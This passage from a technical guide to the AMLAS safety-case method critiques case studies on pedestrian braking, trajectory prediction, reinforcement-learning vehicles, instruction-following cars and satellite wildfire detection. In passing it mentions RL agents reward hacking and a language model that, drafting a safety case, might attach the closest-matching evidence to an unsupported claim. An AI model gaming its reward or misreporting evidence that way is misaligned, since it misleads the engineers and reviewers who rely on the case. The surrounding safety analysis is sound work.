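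The 2025 deployment pattern has a similar gap. Claim G6.4 is that a through-life process will manage any violated assumption, but the diagram has no solution under it. The text calls the deployment assumptions log evidence for the monitoring requirements, but the diagram includes the log only as context, and a list of assumptions doesn't show that anyone is monitoring them.

The wrong labels in version 1 are more of a nuisance, but they can send a reviewer to the wrong document.

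| Place in version 1 | Printed | Should be | In the 2025 article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance claim points under G2.2 | "Data" pattern [W] | Learning pattern [W] | Correct |
| Activity 11 | Internal test data [H], selected model [M] | [O], [V] | Correct |
| Verification pattern | Activity 6 | Activity 13 | Correct in the process diagram |
| Activity 16 | Integration test results (W) | [FF] | Correct, but now called [HH] |
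| Claim G6.2 | Operating scenarios [FF] | [EE] | G6.2 is now a different claim |
| Activity 17 | Inputs [BB], [AA], [Z], [P]; output [CC] | Pattern [GG] with the Stage 6 artefacts; output [HH] | Correct, but now Activity 18, with pattern [II] and output [JJ] |

The article corrects these mistakes but makes new ones. In the data pattern, the claims that should be G3.2 and G3.3 appear as G2.2 and G2.3, which the requirements pattern already uses, so combining all six diagrams produces two different claims called G2.2. The training process diagram identifies [N] as the allocated safety requirements instead of the development data, and the deployment pattern labels the hardware specification [DD], which is the label for the assumptions log.

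It helps to write each artefact's name next to its letter and to state the edition once at the front of the safety case.

### Reviewing the finished argument

AMLAS has no activity for reviewing the completed safety case, so the procedure here is a suggestion. It works best if the reviewer took no part in building the argument.

The reviewer should trace each claim in both directions. Tracing down from SR1 should lead to a document that contains the stated result for this model and this version of the requirements. Tracing up from the documents reveals results that no claim cites. If the verifiers tested the detector on dirty signs and no claim mentions that test, the reviewer should ask why.

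Version 1 of AMLAS has eight places for a justification. A team can fill any of them with a sentence that sounds reasonable, so the reviewer needs to test each one with a question that would expose a weak answer.

| Justification | Question |
|---|---|
| J2.1, translation of the requirements | Which allocated requirements are missing from [H], and which claim covers each of them? |
| J2.2, validation method | Could this method have caught a wrong number, or only a missing condition? |
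| J3.1, types of data requirement | Does anything outside the four types matter, such as the age of the images? |
| J4.1, internal test results | How many models did the team test on this data before one passed? |
| J5.1, verification methods | What kind of failure would all the chosen methods miss? |
| J5.2, formal properties | Can anyone describe a dangerous output that satisfies the formula? |
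| J6.1, operating scenarios | Which known accidents of similar systems does no scenario resemble? |
| J6.2, predicted errors | How many errors in the integration tests were missing from the log? |

The 2025 deployment diagram no longer includes J6.1 and J6.2. The integration test plan must now include a justification of the tests, so the reviewer should look for it there.

The reviewer looks for counter-evidence by trying to show that each important claim is false. Good places to search are the failures in [Z], the undecided proofs, the weaknesses recorded in [U] and the erroneous behaviour log.

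In the worked branch, three missed signs in 2,000 is a good result overall. But suppose two of the three were temporary signs at roadworks, and the test included only 60 temporary signs. The miss rate for those is 3.3%, more than six times the 0.5% limit. If the true rate were at the limit, two or more misses in 60 would happen less than 4% of the time. This doesn't prove that the detector is unsafe at roadworks, because a reviewer who looks for patterns will sometimes find one by chance. But it is enough reason to withhold acceptance of G5.1 for temporary signs until the verifiers have tested several hundred more, or else to narrow the claim and have the car slow down near roadworks.

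Every doubt needs a written outcome: new evidence, a narrower claim, a change to the car, or a risk accepted by a named person. Otherwise the next reviewer will have to rediscover the roadworks problem.

An outside body could do part of this work. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "validator" that government bodies or accredited third parties would use to check a safety case for completeness, consistency and authentic evidence. These checks correspond to the tracing step, but someone who understands cars would still need to judge whether J2.1 is a good reason.

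### Tools

The Visio add-in, which does much of the clerical work, has been free to download since 30 May 2022, according to the University of York's *AAIP launches AMLAS tool to support use of leading methodology* (2022). The University of York's *The AMLAS Tool* explains that the add-in guides the user through the activities, creates the safety case automatically as the user adds artefacts, and tracks how much is left to do. The University of York's user guide describes a button for switching between an activity and its argument, and an overview page with the whole argument. The overview page is the best place to start a review because it shows how the patterns connect.

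The tool's automatic updates to the argument should not reassure anyone too much, because adding a file as [J] puts a solution under G2.3 whatever the file contains. Progress in the tool also measures only the work done, so a safety case with every artefact in place may still have a weak justification at J2.1.

Lee and colleagues want each new test result to update the safety case automatically. This would prevent outdated references like the one in the worked branch. But a new result could appear under G5.5 while the old explanation of the test data stays under G5.9, so an automatic update should also reopen the neighbouring claims.

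Language models could in principle read the artefacts and fill in the blanks. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) cite several attempts to generate assurance cases, or the doubts that could defeat them, with language models. They describe their own method, RAISE, as closer to safety cases written by hand. RAISE is for cars that take instructions in ordinary language, and has one pattern for rejecting dangerous instructions and another for accepting safe ones.

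RAISE is still useful for judging automation because Yu and colleagues write it out as an algorithm. The analyst collects the system's documents, carries out a hazard analysis, builds a library of patterns and fills them in from the results. In the last loop, the analyst finds suitable evidence in the documents for each claim at the bottom of the argument and attaches it. The loop has no step for a claim without suitable evidence. Yu and colleagues expect analysts to look for remaining safety deficits, and an experienced analyst would leave such a claim open, but a language model that followed the steps literally might attach the closest match instead.

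A single accuracy figure for such a model would hide this problem. If the model fills 95% of an argument's 60 blanks correctly, three are wrong, and a result from last month's detector is much harder to spot than a clumsy sentence. A fairer test would be to take a safety case that people have already reviewed, empty the blanks, remove a few of the artefacts and have the model fill in the blanks. The share of removed artefacts that the model reports as missing would matter more than the share of blanks it fills correctly.

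Language models look more promising for suggesting doubts about a safety argument than for supplying its references. A reviewer can dismiss a bad suggestion in a minute, whereas a bad reference may stay in the safety case until after an accident.

### Compliance without safety

The most serious objection to pattern-based arguments is that a team can complete them without making anything safer. The claims are already written and each has a matching artefact, so the team can end up focusing on producing the artefacts.

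This could easily happen in the worked branch. If we replaced MLR3 with the published MLR1, and the test result with a mean average precision of 0.93, every blank would still be filled and every claim would still have its evidence. But as the Stage 2 example showed, a detector can pass MLR1 and miss far too many signs.

Defenders of AMLAS can fairly reply that the argument addresses exactly this mistake. G2.3 is the claim that the translation is valid, and the team has to support it with J2.1, J2.2 and [J]. MLR1 would fail an honest validation against SR1. Picardi and colleagues had also recognised that patterns alone neither specify the evidence for a particular system nor explain how to produce it, so they added a process.

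This reply works well for the requirements pattern, where the team can't write a convincing J2.1 without working through the hazards of its own car. It works less well for the learning pattern. There, the only evidence that the type of model, its parameters and the process are appropriate (G4.5 to G4.7) is the development log, which is written by the people who made those choices. A detailed log might satisfy all three claims even if the detector is mediocre.

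There is also little evidence yet on whether AMLAS makes components safer. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating it through case studies, which they expect to give qualitative insights into whether it is feasible and produces a clear safety case. A clear safety case helps reviewers find the faults in it. Showing that teams using the patterns release safer components would require a different kind of study, such as one that gave several teams the same task and compared the faults that remained.

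### Confirmation bias

The argument starts from the claim that the component is safe, and the team then collects evidence for that claim. Every solution in the six patterns supports a claim, and the patterns have no place for evidence against one. A team under pressure to release can therefore leave unfavorable evidence in an appendix and still have a complete diagram.

AMLAS contains some safeguards. The verifiers try to break the model, G5.2 requires them to be independent, and the deployment argument in version 1 must address predicted errors. The objectives of Stages 2 to 5 also require the argument to explain tradeoffs, assumptions and uncertainties.

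Most of this protection concerns the model, though. The verifiers test the detector, but nobody is assigned to challenge the safety argument. For example, the verifiers may correctly report the two missed signs at roadworks in [Z], and the person filling in G5.5 may then copy only the total.

The 2020 paper by Picardi and colleagues contains a partial remedy for confirmation bias that AMLAS did not keep. Its example argument for confidence in a model includes a claim that the team has identified real situations in which the model is not robust. The evidence for this claim is a list of weaknesses, so whoever supplies it has to look for them. A team can easily add such a claim to the learning argument, next to G4.2. The objection about confirmation bias stands unless the team adds this claim and has a reviewer who is paid to find faults, which together make the bias manageable.

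### How confident should a reader be?

A GSN diagram uses the same arrow for near-certain and doubtful steps. Lee and colleagues distinguish several kinds of reasoning in safety cases, and the stop-sign argument uses at least three. If G2.2 and G2.3 are true, G2.1 follows almost by deduction. The step from 2,000 approaches to G5.1 is statistical. The decision to start from a truck model's weights relies on an analogy between two vehicles. An assurance claim point marks where the team should argue for confidence, but doesn't show how much confidence the result deserves.

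Small doubts add up. The worked branch needs A1.1, G2.3, G5.2, G5.5, G5.6 and G5.9 all to be true. Suppose a reviewer is 95% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the probability that all six hold is

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74.

Confidence that all six claims are true could be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.95, depending on how the doubts about them are related. A reader who sees six well-supported claims will probably feel more confident than that, especially as they form only one branch of the whole argument.

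It is reasonable to attach a probability to a claim like G5.5, because the number comes from counting missed signs. But nobody can count how often a hazard analysis has overlooked something in a car that doesn't exist yet, so the 95% for A1.1 would be a guess. A probability for G1.1 calculated from such numbers would depend on that guess and look more precise than it is.

The objection therefore describes AMLAS correctly, but a single number for the whole safety case would make the problem worse. A safety case is more useful if it puts numbers in the claims that have data behind them, such as "below 0.39% with 95% confidence", and lists the weakest of the remaining claims on the first page with the reason for each doubt. For the stop-sign detector, the list would start with G5.6, which has no evidence yet, and the 60 temporary signs.

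## AMLAS applied to road vehicles

The fullest published use of AMLAS on a vehicle is the safety case for SMIRK, a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians in a driving simulator. Markus Borg and nine colleagues from Swedish research organisations and engineering firms published it in 2022, in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. They believe it was the first complete application of AMLAS that none of the method's inventors co-wrote. Later projects have been narrower in scope.

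| Case | ML component | AMLAS stages | Simulation | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIRK (2022) | Pedestrian detector | All six | Camera, radar, car, road and pedestrians | Project partners and a journal's referees |
| Baidu Apollo (2025) | Model that predicts where other road users will go | 1, 2 and 6 | None | Two of the three authors |
| AMLAS-RL (2025) | Controller that steers a delivery vehicle | 1 to 5, with 6 only in outline | Vehicle and surroundings | None reported |
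| SimLingo (2026) | Driving model that follows instructions in ordinary language | None; a separate method | A driving simulator, but no published test results | None reported |

None of these reviews came from an independent assessor.

### How SMIRK decides to brake

SMIRK runs in ESI Pro-SiVIC, an industrial simulator that supplies the road, the car, a forward-facing camera and a radar. It works in five steps:

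1. The radar finds an object ahead, and the software calculates the time to a collision if neither the car nor the object changes speed or direction.
2. If that time is less than four seconds, a small YOLO detector looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image.
3. If it finds one, an anomaly detector checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data.
4. A rule engine makes simple checks, for example that the pedestrian isn't flying.
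5. If the object passes every check, the car brakes at full power.

The safety case covers steps 2 to 4. The team kept the operational design domain as small as possible so they could finish the whole argument. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road in clear daylight. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at constant speed. At 70 km/h the car covers 78 metres in four seconds, which fits the 80-metre range in most of the requirements.

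The team identified two hazards. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, that person may die, although the driver can still brake. If SMIRK brakes for something harmless, which the team calls "ghost braking", the driver cannot counteract it. The anomaly detector is meant to prevent ghost braking.

### Eight simulated people

The team scripted 616 scenes for each of the simulator's eight human figures. In each scene, the car stands still while the figure crosses the road or walks along it. The scenes cover four walking speeds and various distances and angles. Five simple shapes represent everything that isn't a pedestrian, with 20 scenes each. Together, the scenes produced about 185 GB of labelled images.

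| Data set | Pedestrians | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development data [N] | Man in casual clothes, woman in business casual, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test data [O] | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | Sphere, cone |
| Verification data [P] | Woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

This split is worth copying for new users because no pedestrian figure appears in two sets, so a model that has memorised a figure's clothes gains no advantage in the tests. But the split also leaves only three pedestrian figures in the 208,884 verification images, so the images are much closer to three tests than to 200,000 as evidence of how well the detector works on different pedestrians.

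The split also unbalances the data. The team chose the overall mix of human figures (50% men, 37.5% women and 12.5% children) with Swedish road deaths in mind, where the shares are 57%, 31% and 12%. The three sets have this mix only when combined. The development data contains no children, so the detector had to recognise children without having been trained on any.

### Which requirements SMIRK met

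The team took most of its requirements from earlier work on pedestrian detection. Four of them have limits that can be compared directly with the results on the verification data:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections, within 80 m | At least 93% of images | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | At most 7% of images | 0.18% | 3.2% |
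| False detections, within 80 m | At most 0.1% of images | **0.21%** | 0.015% |
| Series of five images with more than one miss, within 80 m | At most 1% of series | 0.13% | **2.3%** |

Two further requirements limit position error to 50 centimetres and processing time to 100 milliseconds per image. The largest error was 12.8 centimetres, and the slowest image took 51.6 milliseconds. These results come from a small detector in 2022 and do not show what current detectors can do.

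As the requirements are written, neither version of the component met all of them, although the verifiers concluded that SMIRK did. The detector alone made twice as many false detections as the limit allows. Adding the anomaly detector solved that problem, but it also rejected real pedestrians, which raised the figure in the last row to 2.3%, above its limit of 1%. The team's results tables give that limit as 3%, and the text doesn't explain the difference. The same figure was 0.24% on the internal test data, so only the verification data revealed the problem.

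The false detections also show that the tuning data was too narrow. In Stage 4, the developers had set the detector's threshold to meet the 0.1% limit with a margin, but the images they used contained only one kind of shape, the cylinder. When the detector processed images of spheres and cones in the internal tests, its false detections rose to 0.42%.

The first row has a different weakness. The team divided the correct detections by all the images, including those without a pedestrian, so a perfect detector would score only 96.3%. With the empty images excluded, the detector alone found 99.9% of the pedestrians, and the complete component found 98.0%.

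### The construction worker

SMIRK's anomaly detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image (here to 1,024 numbers) and then rebuilds it. It learns from the development data, so it should rebuild unfamiliar images badly. SMIRK rejects an object if the average squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image is above 0.004.

The team first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image, but the background obscured the differences between objects. The autoencoder worked better when given only the detected object, stretched to the average proportions of a pedestrian. It was still unreliable at close range, so SMIRK ignores its output for objects less than 10 metres away.

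In the tests it rejected every shape. Its effect on pedestrians varied greatly between groups:

| Group in the verification data, all distances | Missed by the detector alone | Missed with the anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 74 (0.1%) | 87 (0.1%) |
| Construction worker | 54 (0.1%) | 2,600 (3.8%) |
| Child | 4,126 (6.1%) | 4,329 (6.4%) |
| Running | 716 (1.3%) | 1,882 (3.3%) |
| Walking | 3,538 (2.4%) | 5,134 (3.5%) |
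| Touching the edge of the image | 165 (16.0%) | 226 (21.9%) |

Children have the most misses, and the team shows that nearly all of these occur more than 80 metres away, outside the required range. The team doesn't discuss the construction worker, who is the only man in the verification data and is listed in the published tables as "male pedestrians".

All the worker's extra misses are within 50 metres. The three figures act out the same scenes, so each should account for about a third of the pedestrian images at that range, or 29,000. This gives the worker a miss rate of about 9%, above the 7% limit. SMIRK is also required to recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance. The failure is especially concerning because road workers spend their days on the road. The likely cause is that none of the figures in the development data wears work clothes.

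SMIRK could make this worse because it ignores an object for the rest of the encounter once the anomaly detector has rejected it, so a single wrong rejection can mean that the car never brakes. The share of missed images therefore doesn't show how many people the car would fail to brake for. A team that adds such a monitor should repeat every test with it switched on, separately for each group, and count results by encounter rather than by image.

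### Tests of the whole car

For the integration tests, the team listed the values of six variables, such as the speeds of the pedestrian and the car. These allow 2,430 combinations, and a program picked 25 that together include every pair of values. Another 13 scenarios use shapes instead of pedestrians. The team then repeated the scenarios with random changes of up to 10%.

SMIRK braked for every pedestrian and for none of the shapes. Two of the 25 pedestrian scenarios still ended in a collision, but they count as passes because the top-level requirement is only that SMIRK brakes if and only if a collision is imminent.

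In one of the two cases, the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before it hit a pedestrian who had started 15 metres away. The other is harder to explain, because the car's speed fell only from 16.00 to 15.99 metres per second as a pedestrian ran towards it from 20 metres away. They would need about a second to meet, which should be long enough for full braking to have a visible effect. The recorded delay between the radar's warning and the braking was zero, but that measurement would not include any delay before the warning. A new user should also record when the pedestrian first came into view.

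### What the team learned from using AMLAS

The team found it easy to combine AMLAS with SOTIF (ISO 21448), the automotive standard for hazards caused by inadequate design rather than faults. SOTIF covered the sensors and brakes, while AMLAS specified what evidence to produce for the machine learning component. Work on both could start after an early prototype and still use the lessons from it.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* mainly criticises AMLAS for giving high-level guidance that leaves each project to work out the details. SMIRK's safety case was large even though its operating domain is tiny. The paper names no stage that was especially hard to follow, and most of the difficulties it reports come from machine learning itself.

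The term "false positive" baffled newcomers because the SMIRK team counted a detection as false if the predicted box overlapped too little with the true one, even when it contained part of a pedestrian. The team recommends internal training on the term. Specifying images without pedestrians was also difficult. Nothing appears in a simulator unless someone adds it, so SMIRK's simulated images included no animals, bushes or shadows that look like a person. The team considers the right data requirements for such images an open question.

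Verification was fairly independent. Engineers from Infotiv led it and took no part in developing the model, which another company, Semcon, had led. But three of the authors, including one from Semcon, jointly decided whether the two top-level requirement tests had passed. The companies were so worried about liability that the team removed most traces of who had done what. An assessor would need that information to check claim G5.2, on independence, so a project should agree early on how to keep it.

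The team published the code, the data and the safety case, which makes criticism like this possible. In 2024, Sivakumar and colleagues wrote a safety case for the QCar, a research vehicle made by Quanser. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues explain in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) that this work adapts AMLAS and SMIRK to an existing system and uses only three of the six AMLAS stages.

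### A safety case from public documents

The next project applied Sivakumar's method to a much larger system. Baidu Apollo is an open-source self-driving system with more than 28 ML models. In *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo* (2025), Odu, Belle and Wang wrote a safety case by hand for Apollo's trajectory predictor, which estimates where nearby vehicles and pedestrians will be moments later. They work at York University in Toronto, not the University of York, where AMLAS comes from.

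They had not built Apollo and relied on its public code and on scientific papers. This was enough for the hazard analysis and the system descriptions, but left most of the evidence missing:

| AMLAS evidence | In the Apollo safety case |
|---|---|
| System safety requirements [A] | Four, from a new hazard analysis |
| Validation of the ML safety requirements [J] | Review by domain experts |
| Data, training and model verification (Stages 3 to 5) | None |
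| Erroneous behaviour log [DD] | Left out, on the assumption that there were no errors |
| Integration test results [FF] | Satisfactory, but the paper gives no figures |

The assumption about the log [DD] is the worst of these gaps. A trajectory predictor will sometimes be wrong, because people change their minds, and the log's purpose is to make a team plan for those errors. Odu and colleagues also assume that every obstacle is a vehicle or a pedestrian and that obstacles act independently. The independence assumption fails whenever one car brakes because the car in front of it did.

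The hazard analysis also has a gap, because it never considers a prediction that arrives too late or not at all. Analysts usually combine each function of a system with several guide words, such as "no", "late" and "wrong", to find ways it can fail, but this analysis used only "wrongly".

Most of the ML safety requirements specify "accurate" or "reliable" predictions without giving a number. Only one sets a numerical limit, which is an average distance of 0.001 metres (one millimetre) between predicted and actual positions. This is far smaller than the error in a car's own sensor measurements of another vehicle's position. The paper does not derive this limit or test the predictor against it.

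Two authors reviewed the first draft of the argument against nine criteria, including clarity, ambiguity and the presence of counter-evidence, and used their comments to refine it. The draft averaged 1.28 on a scale from 1 (very high) to 5 (very low). Most of the criteria concern how well an argument is written, so the draft scored well despite a requirement that no predictor could meet.

Odu and colleagues then asked GPT-4o, a language model, to produce the same safety case from the AMLAS patterns, and compared the result with their own version, which they treated as correct. This comparison measures how closely GPT-4o reproduced the human version, but not whether either version is sound.

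AMLAS is still useful to a company that buys a finished component. The company can work through Stages 1 and 2 afterwards to identify what the supplier should have proved. It should then include the claims from Stages 3 to 5 in its GSN diagram, because the diagram would otherwise look complete when it isn't. It should mark these claims with the diamond for missing support and ask the supplier for the evidence.

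### Models that learn by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, the model, usually called an agent, observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a reward. Over many attempts, and without labelled examples, it learns a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state.

Imrie and colleagues, who include the first author of AMLAS, adapted the six stages to this kind of learning and called the result AMLAS-RL.

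| Stage | What changes |
|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Nothing |
| 2. Safety requirements | They describe whole sequences of actions, so they overlap with the requirements on the system |
| 3. Data management | A training plan [N], an internal test plan [O] and a verification plan [P] replace the three data sets |
| 4. Model learning | The development log [U] has to include the reward function |
| 5. Verification | Verifiers follow the plan [P] and look for reward hacking, where the agent earns a high reward through unwanted behaviour |
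| 6. Deployment | The log [DD] records sequences of states that led to a failure |

The training plan includes the choice of simulator, how each attempt starts and ends, and what the developers record. The verification plan stays hidden from the developers, like the verification data in ordinary AMLAS.

The four data properties still apply, but their meanings change. A simulator is accurate if it reproduces the real physics, complete if it covers the whole operating environment, and relevant if it gives the agent the same kind of input as the real sensors. Balance depends on whether the agent explores widely enough and returns to important states. Imrie and colleagues point out that although the reward function belongs to Stage 4, it influences what the agent explores and so affects the data properties of Stage 3.

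According to the paper, each stage still ends with its own argument pattern, but the paper doesn't include any revised patterns. The data pattern needs the most revision, since its claims are about data sets that no longer exist. The verification pattern also needs new wording because it refers to the verification data [P].

### The delivery vehicle

The example is a simulated vehicle that has to reach a goal before its energy runs out. It should avoid an obstacle and spend little time in unsafe zones. The agent reads 48 range sensors and sets the speed of two wheels. Besides running ordinary tests, the verifiers started some trials right next to the obstacle. They also used 5,000 further trials to build a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle's behaviour, from which the program PRISM calculated the same probabilities.

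| | Limit | Internal tests | Random verification tests | Starting near the obstacle | Calculated by PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | | 1,000 | 500 | 250 | |
| Missions that reach the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | **57.6%** | 60.4% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | 20 | 15.94 | 15.51 | **23.48** | 17.52 |
| Missions with a collision | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

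The vehicle passed every general test but missed two of its three requirements when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues therefore advise going back to Stage 3, and only outline Stage 6. The verifiers' decision to test a situation in which they expected trouble is worth copying, because it changed the verdict.

The results are weaker than the table suggests. To show with 95% confidence that at least 60% of missions succeed, the developers would have needed about 626 successes in 1,000, and they had 602. The shortfall in the trials near the obstacle could also be due to chance. The limit on unsafe zones has a bigger problem. The vehicle is required not to stay in them for more than 20 steps, but an average of 16 is compatible with many missions well above 20, so the tests never checked this requirement.

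Two misprints in the paper reverse the intended safety requirements. The reward is the agent's progress minus a penalty, but the penalty for a collision is printed as −10. Subtracting −10 adds 10, so the formula gives the agent 10 points for crashing. In the properties for PRISM, the codes for "collided" and "reached the goal" are swapped, so the properties as printed require the vehicle to crash in at least 60% of missions.

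The results show that the software almost certainly used the right versions. But a reviewer of a real project should check the code rather than the report against the requirement, and could run the reward function by hand on one crash and one success.

The whole study took place in simulation. Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat it with a physical robot, which would test the claim that the simulator is good enough, the hardest part of AMLAS-RL.

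### Cars that take instructions

SimLingo is a driving model that combines vision, language and action. It receives camera images and instructions in ordinary language, and produces driving actions and a written commentary. A passenger could give such a car an unsafe instruction, such as telling it to reverse while someone is standing behind it.

Yu and colleagues argue that existing methods don't suit these systems because they don't address hazards that come from instructions. They cite earlier safety cases for self-driving systems and write their own patterns instead of adapting AMLAS.

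This argument is only partly convincing. In Stage 1 of AMLAS, a team can list "the car obeys a dangerous instruction" as a hazard. The difficulty starts in Stage 2, because whether an instruction is dangerous depends on the scene. An instruction to overtake, for example, may be fatal on some roads but fine on others. Yu and colleagues recognise this and conclude that someone has to label instructions explicitly as safe or dangerous.

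With such labels, much of AMLAS would work again. Each example in the data would pair a scene with an instruction, and testers could count how often the car obeys a dangerous instruction or refuses a safe one. Completeness is the unsolved problem, because passengers can phrase a request in endless ways and a grid of weather and lighting conditions doesn't cover that variation.

The most useful idea in their method, RAISE, is to include "safe events" in the hazard analysis. For nine manoeuvres, such as changing lanes, turning round and reversing, the analysts list both what could go wrong if the car follows a dangerous instruction and what should happen if it follows a safe one. The second list matters because refusing an instruction can also be dangerous, for instance when a passenger shouts "stop" after seeing a child that the camera has missed. Yu and colleagues give a weaker reason, that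 a car which refuses safe instructions would collect penalty points in the simulator. Those points are part of a benchmark, and a real safety case would have to state the harm that refusing could cause.

The SimLingo safety case assumes that the car drives in the CARLA simulator and that its only sensor is a camera. The paper divides its claims into subclaims but reports no test results for them, so it shows how to structure a safety argument but is not evidence that SimLingo is safe. A team with a similar car could use the two top claims, that the model rejects dangerous instructions and accepts safe ones, as allocated safety requirements [E]. The team would then need to set a limit for each kind of error, starting from an estimate of how often passengers are likely to ask for something dangerous.

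## AMLAS applied in aerospace, healthcare and industry

Outside road transport, the fullest published use of AMLAS is a safety case for a neural network that looks for wildfires in satellite images. *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) describes the safety case stage by stage. Two of the paper's four authors helped write AMLAS, and the other two work at Craft Prospect, a space company in Glasgow. The healthcare cases cover fewer stages, but one concerns a product that NHS pathologists have used for real patients.

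### What the wildfire detector has to do

The design has eight small satellites circling the Earth at a height of 450 kilometres. Each carries a camera and a network that marks the burning pixels in an image, then sends the fire's position to a ground station. NASA's existing alert service, FIRMS, can take about 51 hours to report a fire, because its satellites may not return for two days and processing takes another three hours. Running the network on board also saves transmission time, because a satellite needs an eight-minute pass to send about 30 full images but only 0.12 seconds to send 30 text alerts.

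The safety analysis found two hazards: the emergency services miss a fire, or they go to a fire that doesn't exist. Four system requirements follow from these hazards.

| System requirement | Where the limit comes from | ML safety requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Locate a fire within 200 metres | Not stated | Every point of the marked area is less than 6 pixels (180 metres) outside the real fire |
| Alert the services within 3 hours of the fire starting | Not stated | None, because this depends on the orbits and the radio link |
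| Identify 95% of the fires that the camera captures | FIRMS misses 5% | The same, for fires above an accepted threshold of intensity |
| Raise no more false alarms than FIRMS | FIRMS averages 52 a month | At most 52 a month |

A fourth ML safety requirement extends the other three to every listed land type, fire size, fire intensity, level of cloud, time of day and season.

Every ML limit traces back to a hazard, and two have a sensible basis in an existing service, FIRMS, but the numbers still need checking. The requirement allows the detector as many false alarms in Oregon, its target area, as FIRMS now produces across the whole United States (52). The location limit applies only to marked points outside the fire, so a single marked pixel in the middle of a huge fire would satisfy it, although the fire service needs to know how far the fire extends.

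The requirement to find 95% of fires also depends on the camera. The satellite moves over the ground at 7.14 kilometres per second and processes an image every five seconds, so it travels 35.7 kilometres between images. Each image covers 32.5 by 19.6 kilometres. These figures imply a gap of at least three kilometres between the areas photographed, and a fire in the gap doesn't count as missed because the camera never captured it. The network doesn't cause this gap, but the safety case for the whole system has to address it.

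### Training on South America for use in Oregon

The development images came from Landsat 8, an Earth observation satellite, and showed South America in 2018. Hawkins and colleagues chose regions with temperate rainforest, which resembles the forest in the target area. The data requirements call for samples of every combination of the listed conditions, 1,800 in all, but the published data check gives no count for any of them. Landsat 8 may be unable to supply samples for some combinations, because it always passes over a given place at nearly the same local time and so can't cover all three of early morning, midday and late afternoon.

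Resolution is another possible mismatch. Landsat pixels are 30 metres wide, but dividing the area of the planned camera's image by its number of pixels gives widths of 12 to 15 metres. A fire would then span at least twice as many pixels across in the orbital images as in the training images.

A set of rules had labelled the images automatically from seven colour bands, and nobody had corrected the labels by hand. The team noted that the rules may mislabel intense heat in towns as fire.

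The network is a U-Net, a common design for classifying each pixel of an image. The first version worked on tiles of 128 × 128 pixels and missed large areas of fire. The team concluded that the data had too few examples of fires cut off by the edge of a tile, so it divided the images into tiles of 48 × 48 pixels and made the network smaller to match. This is an example of returning from Stage 4 to Stage 3.

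On 1,000 internal test tiles, the average overlap between the predicted and labelled areas (mean IoU) was 0.93. The team counted eight missed fires and no false detections, but both counts depend on thresholds it chose after analysing the scores. A tile counted as a false detection only if the IoU for the pixels without fire was below 0.99. A tile has 2,304 pixels, so the network could mark 23 pixels as fire in a tile with no fire without this counting as a false detection. Those 23 pixels cover about two hectares, while the smallest fire the detector has to find covers about one pixel.

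The eight missed fires are 0.8% of all the tiles, including those without a fire. The detector meets the 95% limit only if at least 160 of the tiles contained a fire.

### The failures in towns

People from another organisation gathered the verification images, which came from New Zealand, North Dakota, Tokyo, New England and the Canadian prairie. They used the FIRMS records to find real fires and didn't tell the developers which images contained fires.

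The detector failed on every urban image, with many false detections. It failed on only one other image, where the marked area was too far from the fire for reasons the team was still investigating. The internal tests had shown no false detections, so the independent data revealed a problem they had missed. The labels are a likely cause. If the rules had labelled hot roofs as fire in both the development data and the internal test data, the network would have learned the mistake and the internal tests would have counted it as correct.

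Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the safety case should state that the model is unsuitable for urban areas. This discloses the limitation, but the published requirements still list urban land as within scope. The team would have to change the environment description [B], tell the fire services, and decide how the satellite should respond when it detects a possible fire at the edge of a town. Suppressing all alerts there would be dangerous, because those fires threaten the most people.

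The verification set also contains no fires between 30 and 100 metres long. It has longer fires, and it has shorter ones that are outside the detector's scope.

### Preparing for orbit

The detector had not flown when the safety case was published. The team ran it on hardware connected to a simulated mission, using real Landsat images of Oregon. The team had planned to check the results against FIRMS, but the two satellites had photographed the area at different times, and a fire can change a lot between images. People therefore judged the images by eye. Because many pixels were ambiguous, the team counted the errors in three ways, from lenient to strict.

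| How strictly the team judged | Missed fires | False detections |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 4 (0.43%) | 27 (2.85%) |
| Critical | 7 (0.76%) | 96 (9.44%) |

Publishing all three counts is much better than choosing one. The missed fires are well within the limit however they are counted. The strictest count of false detections is 96, almost twice the limit of 52 a month, though the paper says it "marginally missed" the limit. Comparing these counts with a monthly limit is also a problem, because the paper describes the 921 detections behind the percentages as coming from "the pass", and eight satellites would pass over Oregon far more than once a month. If the counts cover a single pass, two such passes would break the limit even on the moderate count.

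The University of York's later account, *Autonomous Capabilities and Trusted Intelligent Operations iN Space (ACTIONS)*, also describes a demonstration system in a mission simulator. For operation in orbit, the plan is to compare the alerts with other sources on the ground and send software updates to the satellites. Stage 6 is therefore only partly complete. The integration results also include no processing time, although the network must process each image within five seconds.

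### The AI Clinician

The AI Clinician recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis, a severe infection that causes organs to fail. It learned from the records of intensive care patients through reinforcement learning. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) say in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* that they applied the principles of AMLAS to the system. Two of them, Yan Jia and Ibrahim Habli, co-wrote AMLAS.

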